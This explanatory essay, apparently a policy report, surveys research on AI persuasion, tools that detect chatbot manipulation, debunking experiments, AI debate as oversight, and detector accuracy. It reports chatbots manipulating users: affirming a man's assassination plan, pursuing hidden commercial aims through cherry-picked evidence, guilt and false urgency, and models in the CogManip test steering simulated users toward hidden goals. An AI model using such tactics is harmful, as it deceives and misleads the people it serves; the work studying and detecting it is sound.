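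Someone has to set a threshold to turn a classifier's scores into warnings. If a sentence scores 0.7 for guilt and 0.4 for false urgency, a threshold of 0.6 produces one warning and a threshold of 0.3 produces two. Lower thresholds catch more manipulation but cause more false alarms. Milner and colleagues let users set the threshold with a slider. Kang and colleagues accept more missed cases because they think false alarms damage trust more. That seems right for everyday news, but someone fraudsters have already targeted might reasonably prefer a lower threshold.

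Finally, the software has to show its results to the user. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of DISARM, a tool that labels manipulative tactics during a chat. Participants liked short tags directly under the chatbot's messages. One had felt pushed by the chatbot but could not say how until the tags appeared. Hardly anyone used a detailed panel beside the conversation, so the researchers removed it.

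In one of Barnes's pessimistic scenarios, technology companies reply automatically to false posts and choose whichever messages change the most minds. They end up with something very close to a persuasion machine that promotes the views of experts and authorities. Developers of a detector would run the same risk if they judged its explanations by how many readers they convinced.

### A sentence, a conversation or a hidden aim

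Sentences are the easiest unit to check, but manipulation can build up over many turns. Three compliments look odd in one message but friendly when spread over three. DISARM therefore labels individual replies and also tracks the tactics it finds across the whole conversation.

*CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in language models, also measures the effect on the user. An evaluator compares the user's position at the start and end of the conversation, looking for a change in how the user understands the subject, judges risks or makes decisions. A softer tone does not count as a sign of manipulation. If the woman began by worrying that people would stop working and ended by thinking only about her family's security, that would count.

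This catches slow changes that no single sentence reveals. But a good argument can also change how someone understands a subject, so the evaluator still has to decide whether the chatbot used fair means. *CogManip* makes this easier by examining the model's plans in its private reasoning as well as what it told the user. An ordinary user's detector would often have access only to the conversation.

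Other detectors try to infer what the speaker wants. *CLAIM* (2025) analyses courtroom dialogue. A language model first infers each speaker's intent from the context, then several AI agents use that to judge whether the speaker is being manipulative. This method suits courtrooms because everyone knows which side each lawyer represents.

DISARM's output includes a hidden incentive that the chatbot's tactics might serve. The early version also showed how an assistant without that incentive might have answered, so the woman could have compared her budget advice with a version that did not mention basic income. Smith and colleagues had given their chatbot its hidden aim, so they could check whether the incentive DISARM identified was correct. With a commercial chatbot, nobody outside the company could confirm this without seeing the chatbot's instructions.

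### Marking fallacies in news articles

*Skeptik* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that looks for nine logical fallacies in news articles, including the strawman (attacking a distorted version of an opponent's view), cherry-picking and vagueness. The extension extracts the article's text and sends it to a language model with a definition and example of each fallacy. The model returns the numbers of the suspect sentences with a reason for each, and the extension underlines those sentences in different colours.

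Clicking on a mark opens an explanation in three layers. The top layer briefly explains why the sentence may mislead. The next adds evidence and counterarguments. The last contains a warning about similar arguments the reader may meet elsewhere. This warning is based on *inoculation theory*, which holds that exposure to a weakened form of a persuasive argument helps people resist stronger versions later. Readers can also ask the model about any mark.

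One test article was an opinion piece arguing that Greenland's melting ice is no cause for panic, partly because the annual loss had fallen during the previous decade. Skeptik flagged this as cherry-picking, since a short-term fall does not contradict a long-term rise. A fact-checker who looked only at the individual figures could have missed the problem.

Skeptik's results on an *Economist* article about the Iowa caucuses (local meetings where party members choose candidates) are less convincing. The article said that extreme cold can make matters worse and that forecasters expected a blizzard, which Skeptik flagged as a hasty generalisation. The article also described how a faulty app delayed the 2020 results, which Skeptik flagged as a red herring (an irrelevant distraction). Fan and colleagues present both flags as correct, but bad weather and delayed results are ordinary reasons to doubt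 a voting system.

Under Skeptik's own classification, five of the nine fallacies can require information from outside the article. To recognise cherry-picking, for example, the model needs the information that the author left out. Skeptik gives readers links for searching further, but automatically fetching outside evidence to improve detection is left for later versions.

### Tracking what each speaker believes

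*Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues* (Brännström, Sakama and Nieves, 2025), presented at the AAMAS conference on software agents, starts from a definition of manipulation instead of a list of techniques. In its logic, manipulation requires intent, concealment and a change of belief.

Each argument in a conversation has a strength between 0 and 1, which rises when other arguments support it and falls when they attack it. The logic also records what each speaker believes at each step. If a speaker believes one argument, believes that it supports a second, and believes nothing that attacks the second, they believe the second at the next step. A belief counts as changed when the argument's strength crosses a chosen threshold.

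Their example is a real conversation between a chatbot and a man later sentenced to nine years over an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. He told the chatbot he thought killing her was his purpose, and it replied that this was very wise. When he asked why, it told him he was very well trained.

In the model, his belief in this purpose starts at 0.2, below the threshold of 0.3. The chatbot's approval raises it to 0.8, his own question lowers it to 0.4, and the chatbot's answer about his training restores it to 0.8. The approval counts as a lie because the modelled chatbot disbelieves it, and the answer counts as a bluff because the chatbot neither believes nor disbelieves it. The concealment is that the man accepts the answer to his question without seeing that it also supports the claim that his plan is wise. The intent is that the chatbot knows he has started to doubt that claim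 and expects its answer to change his mind.

The logic can also represent omissions, such as the strategy of introducing an argument for a conclusion while hiding another that would have affected what the listener concluded. A chatbot that reports six good trials and hides 14 others fits this description, and a list of suspicious phrases would not catch it.

But an observer can see only the words of a conversation. Brännström and colleagues supplied the beliefs in their example themselves, and nobody can say whether the real chatbot disbelieved anything. They leave automatic analysis of real dialogues to future work. For now, the logic mostly specifies what someone must establish to show that manipulation took place.

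### Rewriting a text without its rhetoric

Barnes suggested another tool for readers, a browser extension or augmented-reality device that would edit text and video to present the same ideas without powerful rhetoric or charisma, or with less attractive actors. Tools that do this for text already exist.

The extension by Kang and colleagues has one button that replaces a flagged passage with a more neutral version and another that restores the original. In automatic mode, it covers each new post until the rewrite is ready, so the reader doesn't see the original wording first. Kang and colleagues know of no standard test of whether such rewrites remove the manipulation while keeping the meaning.

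*Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (Inoshita, 2026) tested a similar approach on 800 news items. A classifier scored each item from 0 to 1 for anger, fear and surprise combined, and a language model rewrote it in calmer words. The average score fell by 13%, or by 19% when the model also added a sentence of background.

Rewriting hardly changed world news, because words like "explosion" and "attack" described what had happened. A separate model judged that 1.9% of the plain rewrites contradicted the original. At that rate, someone who read 50 rewritten items a day would come across about one contradiction.

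### One paragraph, several detectors

Suppose the chatbot had written this to the woman with the budget:

> You've clearly thought about this more carefully than most people. Six separate trials found that people on a basic income kept working, and experts agree that it gives families security. Your department closes in March. Parents who wait until then to speak up usually wish they had done it sooner, for their children's sake.

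The closing date is correct and the six trials are real, but the chatbot chose the six best of the 20 that researchers have run. Nobody has studied parents' regrets. The table shows the probable result of applying each approach to the paragraph.

| Approach | Would flag | Would miss | Would need beyond the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and phrase matching | "Experts agree" | The missing trials and most of the emotional pressure | Nothing, but it finds little |
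| Skeptik | Unsupported claims about experts and parents | The missing trials, unless the model already knew of them; the flattery | Results of all 20 trials |
| DISARM | Flattery, appeal to authority, a possible hidden incentive | The missing trials | Earlier messages, and the company's instructions to confirm the incentive |
| The logic of belief change | A planned change of belief with contrary evidence hidden | Guilt that changes what she does without changing what she believes | What she and the chatbot believed and intended at each step |
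| Neutral rewriting | The compliment, the urgency and the guilt, which it would remove | The missing trials | Results of all 20 trials |

A neutral rewrite might read: "Six trials found that people on a basic income kept working. Some experts think it gives families security. Your department closes in March." This sounds like a balanced briefing, so she might trust it more than the original. The software would have removed the phrases most likely to make her suspicious and kept the most misleading part.

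To find the missing trials, a detector would have to search for other research on the subject, as in the second step of Forethought's design. Searching is much slower and more expensive than checking the wording.

### The objection that rhetoric is not a fault

Much of what detectors flag is not wrong in itself. A fire officer who frightens people out of a burning building is doing a good job, and a charity can describe a real famine with feeling because famines are terrible. The definition of loaded language covers both cases. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* treats how far anyone can separate rational persuasion from manipulation as a partly empirical question.

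A detector that flags all strong feeling would have the same weakness as making AI less persuasive, because it would weaken true and false claims alike. Suppose instead that warnings appear only on misleading passages. If a writer could otherwise convince 80% of readers of any claim, true or false, and the warnings cut this to 40% for false claims, readers would be twice as likely to be convinced by a true claim as by a false one. A reader who initially gave a claim a 50% chance of being true could then justifiably raise that to 67% after being convinced.

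Flagging rhetoric in general could still help if false claims depend on it more than true ones do. There is some evidence that they do. When Fan and colleagues ran Skeptik on 3,825 articles, those that professional raters considered less reliable tended to have more flagged fallacies per thousand words. But the correlation was only about 0.3, so plenty of reliable articles must have had many flags too.

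Forethought's answer is to flag only what is both persuasive and misleading. This is the right target, but Forethought's list of things to flag includes emotionally loaded language, which is not always misleading. Judging what is misleading also requires deciding what is true, which is the main difficulty with a truth constraint. A detector's mistakes would probably do less harm than those of a truth constraint, since readers can still see and judge a sentence that has been unfairly underlined, and can choose another detector if they distrust the first.

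Software could also report a technique without condemning it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the source of DISARM's list of tactics, treats identifying manipulation and judging its morality as separate tasks. A detector could point out that a message appeals to guilt and let the reader decide whether the guilt is deserved.

Cautious wording serves a similar purpose. Skeptik's flags begin "This may be an example of", and those in *ExTax* describe language that "may be intended" to cause fear or anger. "Our goal isn't to tell people what to think," Fan Lei, who led the work on Skeptik, told Arizona State University. But one expert who tried Skeptik found some of its explanations vague, and Fan and colleagues accept that tentative wording is not enough of a safeguard. If every flag contains "may", readers cannot tell the strong ones from the weak ones, so it would help to show a confidence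 level for each.

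## What would be lost if AI persuaded less

Suppose the woman with the budget had heard a false rumour that a basic income would abolish her state pension, and the chatbot had shown her the clause protecting it. Her rating might have risen from 35 to 50, the same increase the company's one-sided statistics produced. An engineer who measured only how much her belief changed could not tell the two conversations apart, and a method that reduced the effect of one would probably reduce the effect of the other.

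How much would be lost by making AI less persuasive depends on whether developers can do so without also making it worse at informing, explaining and advising.

### Persuading with information

The largest body of evidence comes from three experiments on political persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. The experiments took place between December 2024 and May 2025 with British adults, and tested models ranging from one small enough for a laptop, with half a billion parameters, to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The models argued for positions on 707 political issues, which the researchers balanced between left and right. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

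The table shows how much each change added to the models' persuasive effect and what happened to the share of their claims that a fact-checking AI rated as accurate.

| Change | Persuasive effect, in points | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in pretraining | +1.6 | Higher in larger models, if post-training was the same |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.5 | Down 12.5 percentage points |
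| Picking replies with a reward model (open models) | +2.3 | Down 2.2 percentage points |
| Imitating earlier successful dialogues (open models) | +0.3, indistinguishable from zero | Up 4.9 percentage points |
| A prompt to rely on facts and evidence | +2.3 | 62%, against 78% with other prompts, for the newer GPT-4o |

Personalisation added 0.4 points. The reward model added only 0.6 points to commercial models, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar to give it much choice.

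The researchers tried eight prompts, including ones that instructed the model to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views at length before arguing. The prompt to supply facts worked best. The prompts to appeal to moral values and to draw out the listener's views did worse than an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible.

When prompted to supply facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all the versions the researchers tested, and 75% among the commercial models. These are correlations, and a prompt that adds facts may change other things, such as how confident the model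 sounds. But the correlations fit the finding that AI lost its lead over elite debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did.

Newer models seem to supply more information even when the prompt stays the same. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot given the same persuasion prompt as older models, and some of the same issues, made about 2.9 times as many claims per message.

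Most of the claims in the original experiments were accurate (81%), but the most persuasive versions did worse. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what would happen if someone combined the best model, prompt and training. The effect would rise from an average of 9.4 points to 15.9, and to 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. The number of claims per conversation would rise from 5.6 to 22.5, and the inaccurate share from 16% to 30%. Multiplying these figures gives a rough idea of what a listener would hear:

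| Version | Accurate claims | Inaccurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Most persuasive | 15.8 | 6.8 |

Supporters of limits can cite this result because the listener hears more than seven times as many false claims. They can add that imitating good dialogues made the models more accurate but not more persuasive, so a developer can apparently improve accuracy alone. Opponents can cite the result too, because the listener also hears more than three times as many true claims. They can argue that an AI that persuades by informing must inform less to become less persuasive.

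Opponents can also argue that falsehoods were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason those claims persuade. But the rise was small, so the test is weak evidence of how persuasive a model would be if it constantly made things up.

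The two sides are arguing about different limits. Developers would lose little by declining to train models for persuasion, since that training mostly added more claims of declining quality. Capping how far any conversation may change someone's views would sacrifice more, because it would also limit the accurate claims. Those sixteen claims are less valuable, though, if the chatbot chose them all to support the same side.

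### Taking a debunking conversation apart

*Just the Facts* tests which parts of a persuasive conversation change people's minds. In the first of its two experiments, 1,290 American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated its truth at 82 out of 100 on average. GPT-4 then argued against the theory, and Costello, Pennycook and Rand changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

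| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary debunking | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. The AI still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked them to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

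When the researchers told the AI to inform, it did much less to build rapport but rebutted the theory about as thoroughly, and belief fell just as far. A developer could therefore stop a model from trying to persuade, and have it build much less rapport, and people would still change their minds. This would preserve the corrections, but it also means that telling chatbots to "just inform" won't stop them from shifting opinions, since a company could have its chatbot give people only facts that support one side.

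Each altered version had only 127 to 164 participants, so the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points. It could have missed a change that reduced the effect by a third. For example, disclosure made no detectable difference here, but *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion on political issues.

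The result for short replies also seems to conflict with other evidence. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that limiting the length of a model's replies can make it less persuasive, as happened to the AI that faced the elite debaters. But that AI had a much tighter limit, about 50 words per reply, which also slowed it down. The debunking AI's replies shrank from about 410 words to about 195, and it cut social niceties before it cut evidence.

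How much extra facts persuade may also depend on the subject. Someone who thinks the Moon landing was fake because the flag appeared to wave needs to hear about the rod along its top edge, and 20 further facts may add little. No single fact settles whether a policy such as a basic income is good, so each new favourable figure can move people a bit further. If so, a limit of around 200 words would weaken one-sided political campaigning more than it would weaken corrections.

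#### When the facts are not in yet

Facts are scarce just after a shocking event, when many conspiracy theories begin. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested debunking within days of two such events. They recruited 472 people after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All suspected a conspiracy. Some talked to a debunking AI, some read a list of the known facts, and some chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

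Compared with the unrelated chat, the debunking AI lowered belief by 7.0 points in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second. The list of facts lowered it by only about one point in each, which complicates the idea that only facts matter. But in the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, a single message answering the participant's own reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about something else. A back-and-forth exchange seems to add only a little to a tailored message. The list probably did less because it didn't respond to what the particular reader believed.

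Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI used fewer facts and arguments than it does against older conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution while information was missing, asked questions, and recommended credible sources. People became less confident that there was a conspiracy, but no more confident in the official explanation. That seems the right response when there is hardly an official explanation to trust.

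The evidence for lasting benefits is mixed. Two months later, after a second gunman targeted Trump, participants' odds of thinking the truth would be hidden from most people were about half as high in the debunking group as in the other groups. After the Kirk experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants about a shooting at a Michigan church and found no difference between the groups, although those who had talked to the debunking AI scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

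### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined how often chatbots use persuasive techniques in ordinary conversations, where most users want neither a debate nor a correction. They took 40 questions from Reddit forums about marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of how things work. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, using an AI to play the user in 15 different styles. They told the model to be persuasive in some conversations and gave it hardly any instructions in the rest.

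Without being told to persuade, the models used at least one of 40 listed techniques in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. Human commenters did so in 63% of their answers to the same questions. The models used logical appeals most often, in 69% of their replies, compared with only 23% of the humans'. Framing was second, in 34% of the models' replies. Humans relied more than the models on negative emotion and personal testimony.

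The first figure depends on a very broad definition of persuasion. If giving a reason counts, so does explaining why the sky is blue. The audit also counted techniques without measuring their effect on people's beliefs, which it could not have done because its users were simulated. A rule against unrequested persuasion would need a much narrower list of techniques.

The comparison with models instructed to persuade is more useful. With those instructions, logical appeals became only slightly more common, rising to 77% of replies, while framing rose to about 53% and encouraging the user to reflect fell from about 21% to under 4%. A developer who wanted an assistant to explain without pushing could therefore leave the reasoning alone, discourage slanted framing, and reward the model for inviting people to think a question through. The mix of techniques also varied between models, which suggests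 that training can change it. Qwen3 used far more emotional support than the others, and Claude Sonnet 4 used more logic and evidence.

### Six uses of persuasion

#### Correcting false beliefs

Correcting a false belief means changing it, so this use depends on belief change. The correction has to offer specific evidence and reasoning that address the person's own reasons for the belief. According to the debunking experiments, it can still work without a hidden aim, with much less rapport, and with about half the words.

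The loss from making AI less persuasive would be substantial. Among people who started out more convinced than not, 16.5% crossed the midpoint of the scale after ordinary debunking in the first *Just the Facts* experiment and 23% did in the second, compared with 1.5% of those who chatted about something else. Even people who called the theory very or extremely important to their view of the world moved by an average of 8 points. These findings all concern conspiracy theories, which usually have a large body of evidence against them. Corrections may be less effective where the evidence is thinner or where the false belief is about a neighbour.

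#### Tutoring

Much teaching supplies knowledge where the student had no view, though some has to change a belief, such as a physics student's belief that heavy objects fall faster. A tutor needs clear explanations, examples and questions that reveal what the student has misunderstood. Convincing a student without explaining anything is of little use, because the student will fail the next problem.

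The closest experiments concern political knowledge. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 2,858 people in Britain looked into topics such as immigration and climate change. Those who used a chatbot came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to the same extent as those who used a search engine. They also finished in about 18 minutes instead of 20.

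Telling the chatbot to be persuasive, or to flatter the user's existing views, made no difference to what people learned. This is some evidence that a developer could remove persuasive instructions from a tutor without reducing what people learn. However, the persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, so the effects of arguing for and against the truth may have cancelled out. Luettgau and colleagues also did not test a model with its persuasive ability removed, and such a model might explain things less well.

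An AI tutor can even make overconfident people less sure of themselves. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave Californian voters a chatbot that drew on the official guide to the 2024 referendums. Compared with a digital version of the guide, it helped them answer in-depth questions and reduced their overconfidence. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) concludes that people's engagement and confidence in their own abilities matter more than the explanations they receive. If that holds in schools, encouragement is one persuasive technique a tutor should keep, to help stop pupils from giving up.

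#### Health advice

Some health advice only has to inform. In an experiment that Taylor and Richey report in *AI chatbots and political learning*, people learned about vaccine safety from ChatGPT about as well as from Google, and better than people who had neither. But most smokers already know that smoking is dangerous. They need help acting on that knowledge, and a plan, a small first step or an appeal that mentions their children may help more than another statistic.

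The petition experiments, in which facts were the weakest strategy, support this. But stopping smoking takes months, while signing a petition takes a minute, so applying the result to smoking is speculative. If it does apply, a general ban on emotional techniques would do the most damage in health.

Persuasion can also go badly wrong in mental-health conversations. In the spontaneous persuasion audit, encouragement appeared in 53% of replies in these conversations, compared with 20% overall. Poungpeth and colleagues say this is arguably appropriate, but warn that constant affirmation may confirm harmful beliefs or discourage people from seeing a professional. An adviser could drop praise for the patient's opinions, fear that exceeds the actual risk, and figures that don't help the patient. In one of the audit's examples of such figures, a depressed student who asks for help with coursework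 is told that demand for campus counselling has risen by 40%.

#### Drafting a speech

A campaigner who asks a chatbot for help with a speech wants a text that will change other people's minds, not her own. This kind of request is common. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seeking information, writing and processing documents together made up 89.5% of what users asked for in political conversations.

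Speech-writing needs nearly every honest technique, including stories, rhythm, humour and emotion, and a eulogy without feeling would be a bad one. AI-written text can also change opinions without a conversation. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, reading a 200-word message moved opinions by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did, roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

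Removing the model's ability to persuade would therefore spoil the drafts, while only training it not to persuade its own users would leave them intact. The model could also write the drafts without inventing evidence or slipping in its own opinions. Such opinions are a real risk, as Poungpeth and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and others in which writing with an opinionated language model affected the writers' own views.

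An AI that writes good speeches can also write good propaganda, so letting people use it for speeches means accepting that some will paste the results into messages to strangers.

#### Negotiating

Suppose a seller would accept £80 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to £100. Any price in between leaves both better off, so an AI that talks the price up from £85 to £95 only moves £10 from the buyer to the seller. Two sides with equally forceful AIs would lose little if both switched to weaker ones.

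Now suppose the buyer needs the bicycle tomorrow. Delivering it early costs the seller £5 and is worth £15 to the buyer. An AI that finds this out and explains it makes the pair £10 better off in total. To do this, it has to ask questions, give accurate information and make credible offers. It has to change some beliefs, because each side must learn what the other can accept, but it could do without false deadlines and invented rival bidders at no loss to the pair as a whole.

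Today's models may be better at pressing a case than at finding out what the listener needs to know. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 persuaded people by giving them large amounts of information. The same approach failed against a perfectly rational program that needed particular facts and could penalise irrelevant ones. If negotiation between people works similarly, limiting how much information a model can give might force it to ask better questions, but the researchers did not test this.

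#### Debate between AIs

Some AI safety researchers want to use persuasion to supervise AI. In their proposal, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question too hard for a human to settle alone, such as whether a long program contains a hidden flaw. A human judge then picks a winner. They hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, which would give the honest side an advantage even when both debaters know far more than the judge. Of the six uses, this one depends most directly on changing beliefs, because its only output is the judge's verdict.

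*Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan et al., 2024) states its result in its title. A small calculation shows how this can happen, though it is surprising if persuasion is simply dangerous.

Suppose a judge starts at 50 on a scale where 100 means complete confidence in the true answer. The honest debater moves her up 30 points and the dishonest one moves her down 20, so she ends at 60 on average. Her mood, fatigue and misunderstandings add random variation with a standard deviation of 10 points, so she ends above 50, and chooses correctly, about 84% of the time. If a developer made both debaters half as persuasive, she would end at 55 on average and, with the same random variation, choose correctly only 69% of the time.

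The benefit disappears if the dishonest debater is as persuasive as the honest one. The judge is then right half the time, and making the debaters stronger or weaker would not help her. Debate works, and more persuasive debaters help, only while *a* is larger than *b*.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their comparison with expert persuaders that AI systems with goals of their own could sway their human auditors. Debate adds a safeguard that an ordinary audit lacks, an equally capable opponent, but this would fail if both debaters shared the same hidden goal. Organisers could remove flattery, emotional appeals and any advantage in length without weakening the honest side, and could let the judge check quotations automatically. The dishonest side must still be able to argue for a falsehood, because the test depends on it. But debates could be run in a laboratory on models that the public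 never uses, so a limit on public chatbots need not prevent them.

### Measuring the trade-off directly

The existing experiments each measure part of what would be lost. Those on political persuasion measure how far opinions move, but mostly on questions with no agreed answer. The debunking experiments measure only movement towards the truth. A direct test would make one model less persuasive in several ways and measure, in the same experiment, how well it still persuades people of true claims and of false ones.

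Researchers could choose a few hundred checkable but unfamiliar claims that aren't dangerous to believe. They would randomly assign each participant to a version of the model and to a true or a false claim. One version would be unchanged, while others could have a strict word limit, an instruction only to inform, additional training against persuasion, or a truth constraint. A control group would discuss something else. At the end, the researchers would tell everyone the correct answer.

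For each version, the main result would be a ratio:

cost = fall in the shift towards true claims ÷ fall in the shift towards false claims

If the original model moves people 12 points towards either kind of claim and a weaker version moves them 6, the weaker version loses 6 points of useful persuasion and prevents 6 points of harmful persuasion, a ratio of 1. In the truth-constraint experiment with GPT-4o, the ratio was (12.9 − 11.0) ÷ (11.9 − 4.6), or about 0.26. This is only a rough guide, because the two versions of the AI talked to separate samples of people.

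Researchers should measure more than changes in belief. For tutoring, they should also ask participants to solve a new problem that depends on the same idea. For advice, they should record what people did a month later. A model that changed beliefs less but taught just as well would show that the ability to persuade can be separated from the ability to teach.

The versions would also have to differ in only one respect at a time. As *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains, random assignment shows the effect of being assigned to a kind of conversation, but not of what was said in it. A talkative participant will draw more facts out of a chatbot than a bored one, and may also be easier to persuade. To learn whether the number of facts matters, researchers have to vary that number themselves instead of comparing the conversations afterwards.

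Such an experiment would need well over a thousand participants in each group to detect a loss of 2 points. *Just the Facts* could detect differences of about 6.5 points, and the number of participants required grows with the square of the precision, so each group would have to be about ten times as large as in that study. The experiments on political persuasion had far more than a thousand participants in total, so a body such as AISI could run the study.

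## How accurately manipulation can be detected

A detector would leave all six uses of persuasion intact, but whether it protects anyone depends on how often its warnings are right. Developers measure this in several ways, and a detector can score very well on one measure and badly on another.

### How to score a detector

Suppose 10 of 100 messages are manipulative, and a detector flags 12 messages, eight of them correctly. Its *recall*, the share of manipulative messages it catches, is 80%. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, is 67%. Its *accuracy*, the share of all messages it classifies correctly, is 94%, but this figure is misleading because a program that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate.

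These scores assume that the people who labelled the messages were right, but labellers often disagree. A simple agreement rate can hide this. Two people who each picked 10% of messages at random and called them manipulative would agree 82% of the time, because both would say no to most messages. Researchers therefore correct for chance:

agreement = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

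If the two people agreed on 91% of messages, their score would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than guessing. When labellers score far below 1, a detector that matched one group of them perfectly would only reproduce that group's opinion.

### Tests of detectors

Early tests used material that people had made for other people. Some were shared tasks, in which research teams compete to label the same examples correctly. In one from 2024, teams looked for persuasion techniques in about 10,000 memes. The MentalManip dataset, from the same year, has 13,000 annotations of manipulation in film dialogue, and other researchers have used reality television and court transcripts. *The Hidden Puppet Master* surveys these collections and notes that most are not linked to any measure of whether anyone's beliefs changed. Films are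 also an odd source for studying hidden influence, since scriptwriters usually want the audience to notice it.

*DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models detect harmful chatbot replies. It used 401 requests, each with a harmful reply and a safe one. Experts in AI safety, psychology and ethics sorted them into seven kinds of harm, with an agreement score of 0.68, which is good for this subject. Six language models then judged whether the harmful replies were safe and what kind of harm they involved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 91% accuracy on physical harm but only 79% on harm to autonomy, the category that covers deception and coercive persuasion. The weakest model, Qwen-2.5-72B, scored 75% and 65% on the same two categories. All six models scored lowest on autonomy.

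Current models would very likely do better than these. But in the test that Asif and colleagues describe, the models judged only the harmful replies, so the results don't measure false alarms, and a program that called every reply unsafe would have caught all the harmful ones.

*CogManip* is more recent and much larger. It tests how manipulative models are, but its results depend on an AI judge recognising manipulation. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses in each of 1,000 scenarios. GPT-4o played the user, and another copy of GPT-4o then scored every conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, such as fabrication, false urgency and emotional blackmail. Four models averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower than those four, despite being one of the most capable models tested.

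To check the AI judge, the researchers had 14 people score 1,680 of the conversations. These people used the scale so differently that the researchers had to adjust for each person's scoring habits before comparing their scores with the AI's. After this adjustment, the correlation between human and AI scores was 0.46, so one accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the other. The judge could also read the model's private reasoning, and was told to give points for even one extra sympathetic sentence if the model had planned it.

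In 13,000 conversations, the judge found no cases of the crudest strategies, which were denying facts the user had described and sticking to an error after the user had pointed it out. The most common strategies included excessive empathy and pretending to be neutral while steering the user. Both are hard to identify from the wording alone, because a sincere assistant can also be sympathetic or neutral.

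The best recent figures for a detector come from a Google DeepMind paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues built an AI judge that looks for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency, and tested it on two sets of chatbot replies.

| Replies | Who labelled them | Accuracy | Precision |
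|---|---|---|---|
| Clear examples | Two to five professors who study manipulation or influence | 95% | 93% |
| Borderline examples | Two people following written definitions | 57% | 70% |

The AI judge's recall on the clear examples was 94%. Akbulut and colleagues also asked experts about a small number of borderline ones. The experts' agreement with the judge was 0.15, and with the ordinary labellers it was slightly below zero. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has learned something more stable than lay opinion. It may have, but 0.15 is very low. Liang and colleagues found similarly poor agreement when they asked people to label paltering. For many borderline messages, there may be no settled answer for a detector to find.

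### When manipulation is rare

A detector with high accuracy scores can still be wrong about most of the messages it flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages are manipulative, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of the manipulative messages and 90% of the innocent ones. It flags 18 manipulative messages and 98 innocent ones, so only about 16% of its 116 flags are correct.

The same detector looks very different where manipulation is common.

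| Manipulative messages per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

A test set in which half the examples are manipulative therefore makes a detector look much better than it would be in daily use. The bottom row might describe the inbox of someone fraudsters have already targeted. The top row is probably closer to an ordinary person's conversations with a chatbot. When Akbulut and colleagues simulated conversations in which the model only had to help the user reach a decision, 1.9% of its replies contained a manipulative cue.

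Their own judge would do better than the one in the table, but most of its flags would still be wrong. Its scores on the clear examples imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 4.6% of innocent replies. If it did equally well on 1,000 everyday messages, 20 of them manipulative, it would flag about 19 correctly and 45 wrongly, so about 30% of its flags would be correct. Everyday messages include borderline ones, so the true percentage would be lower.

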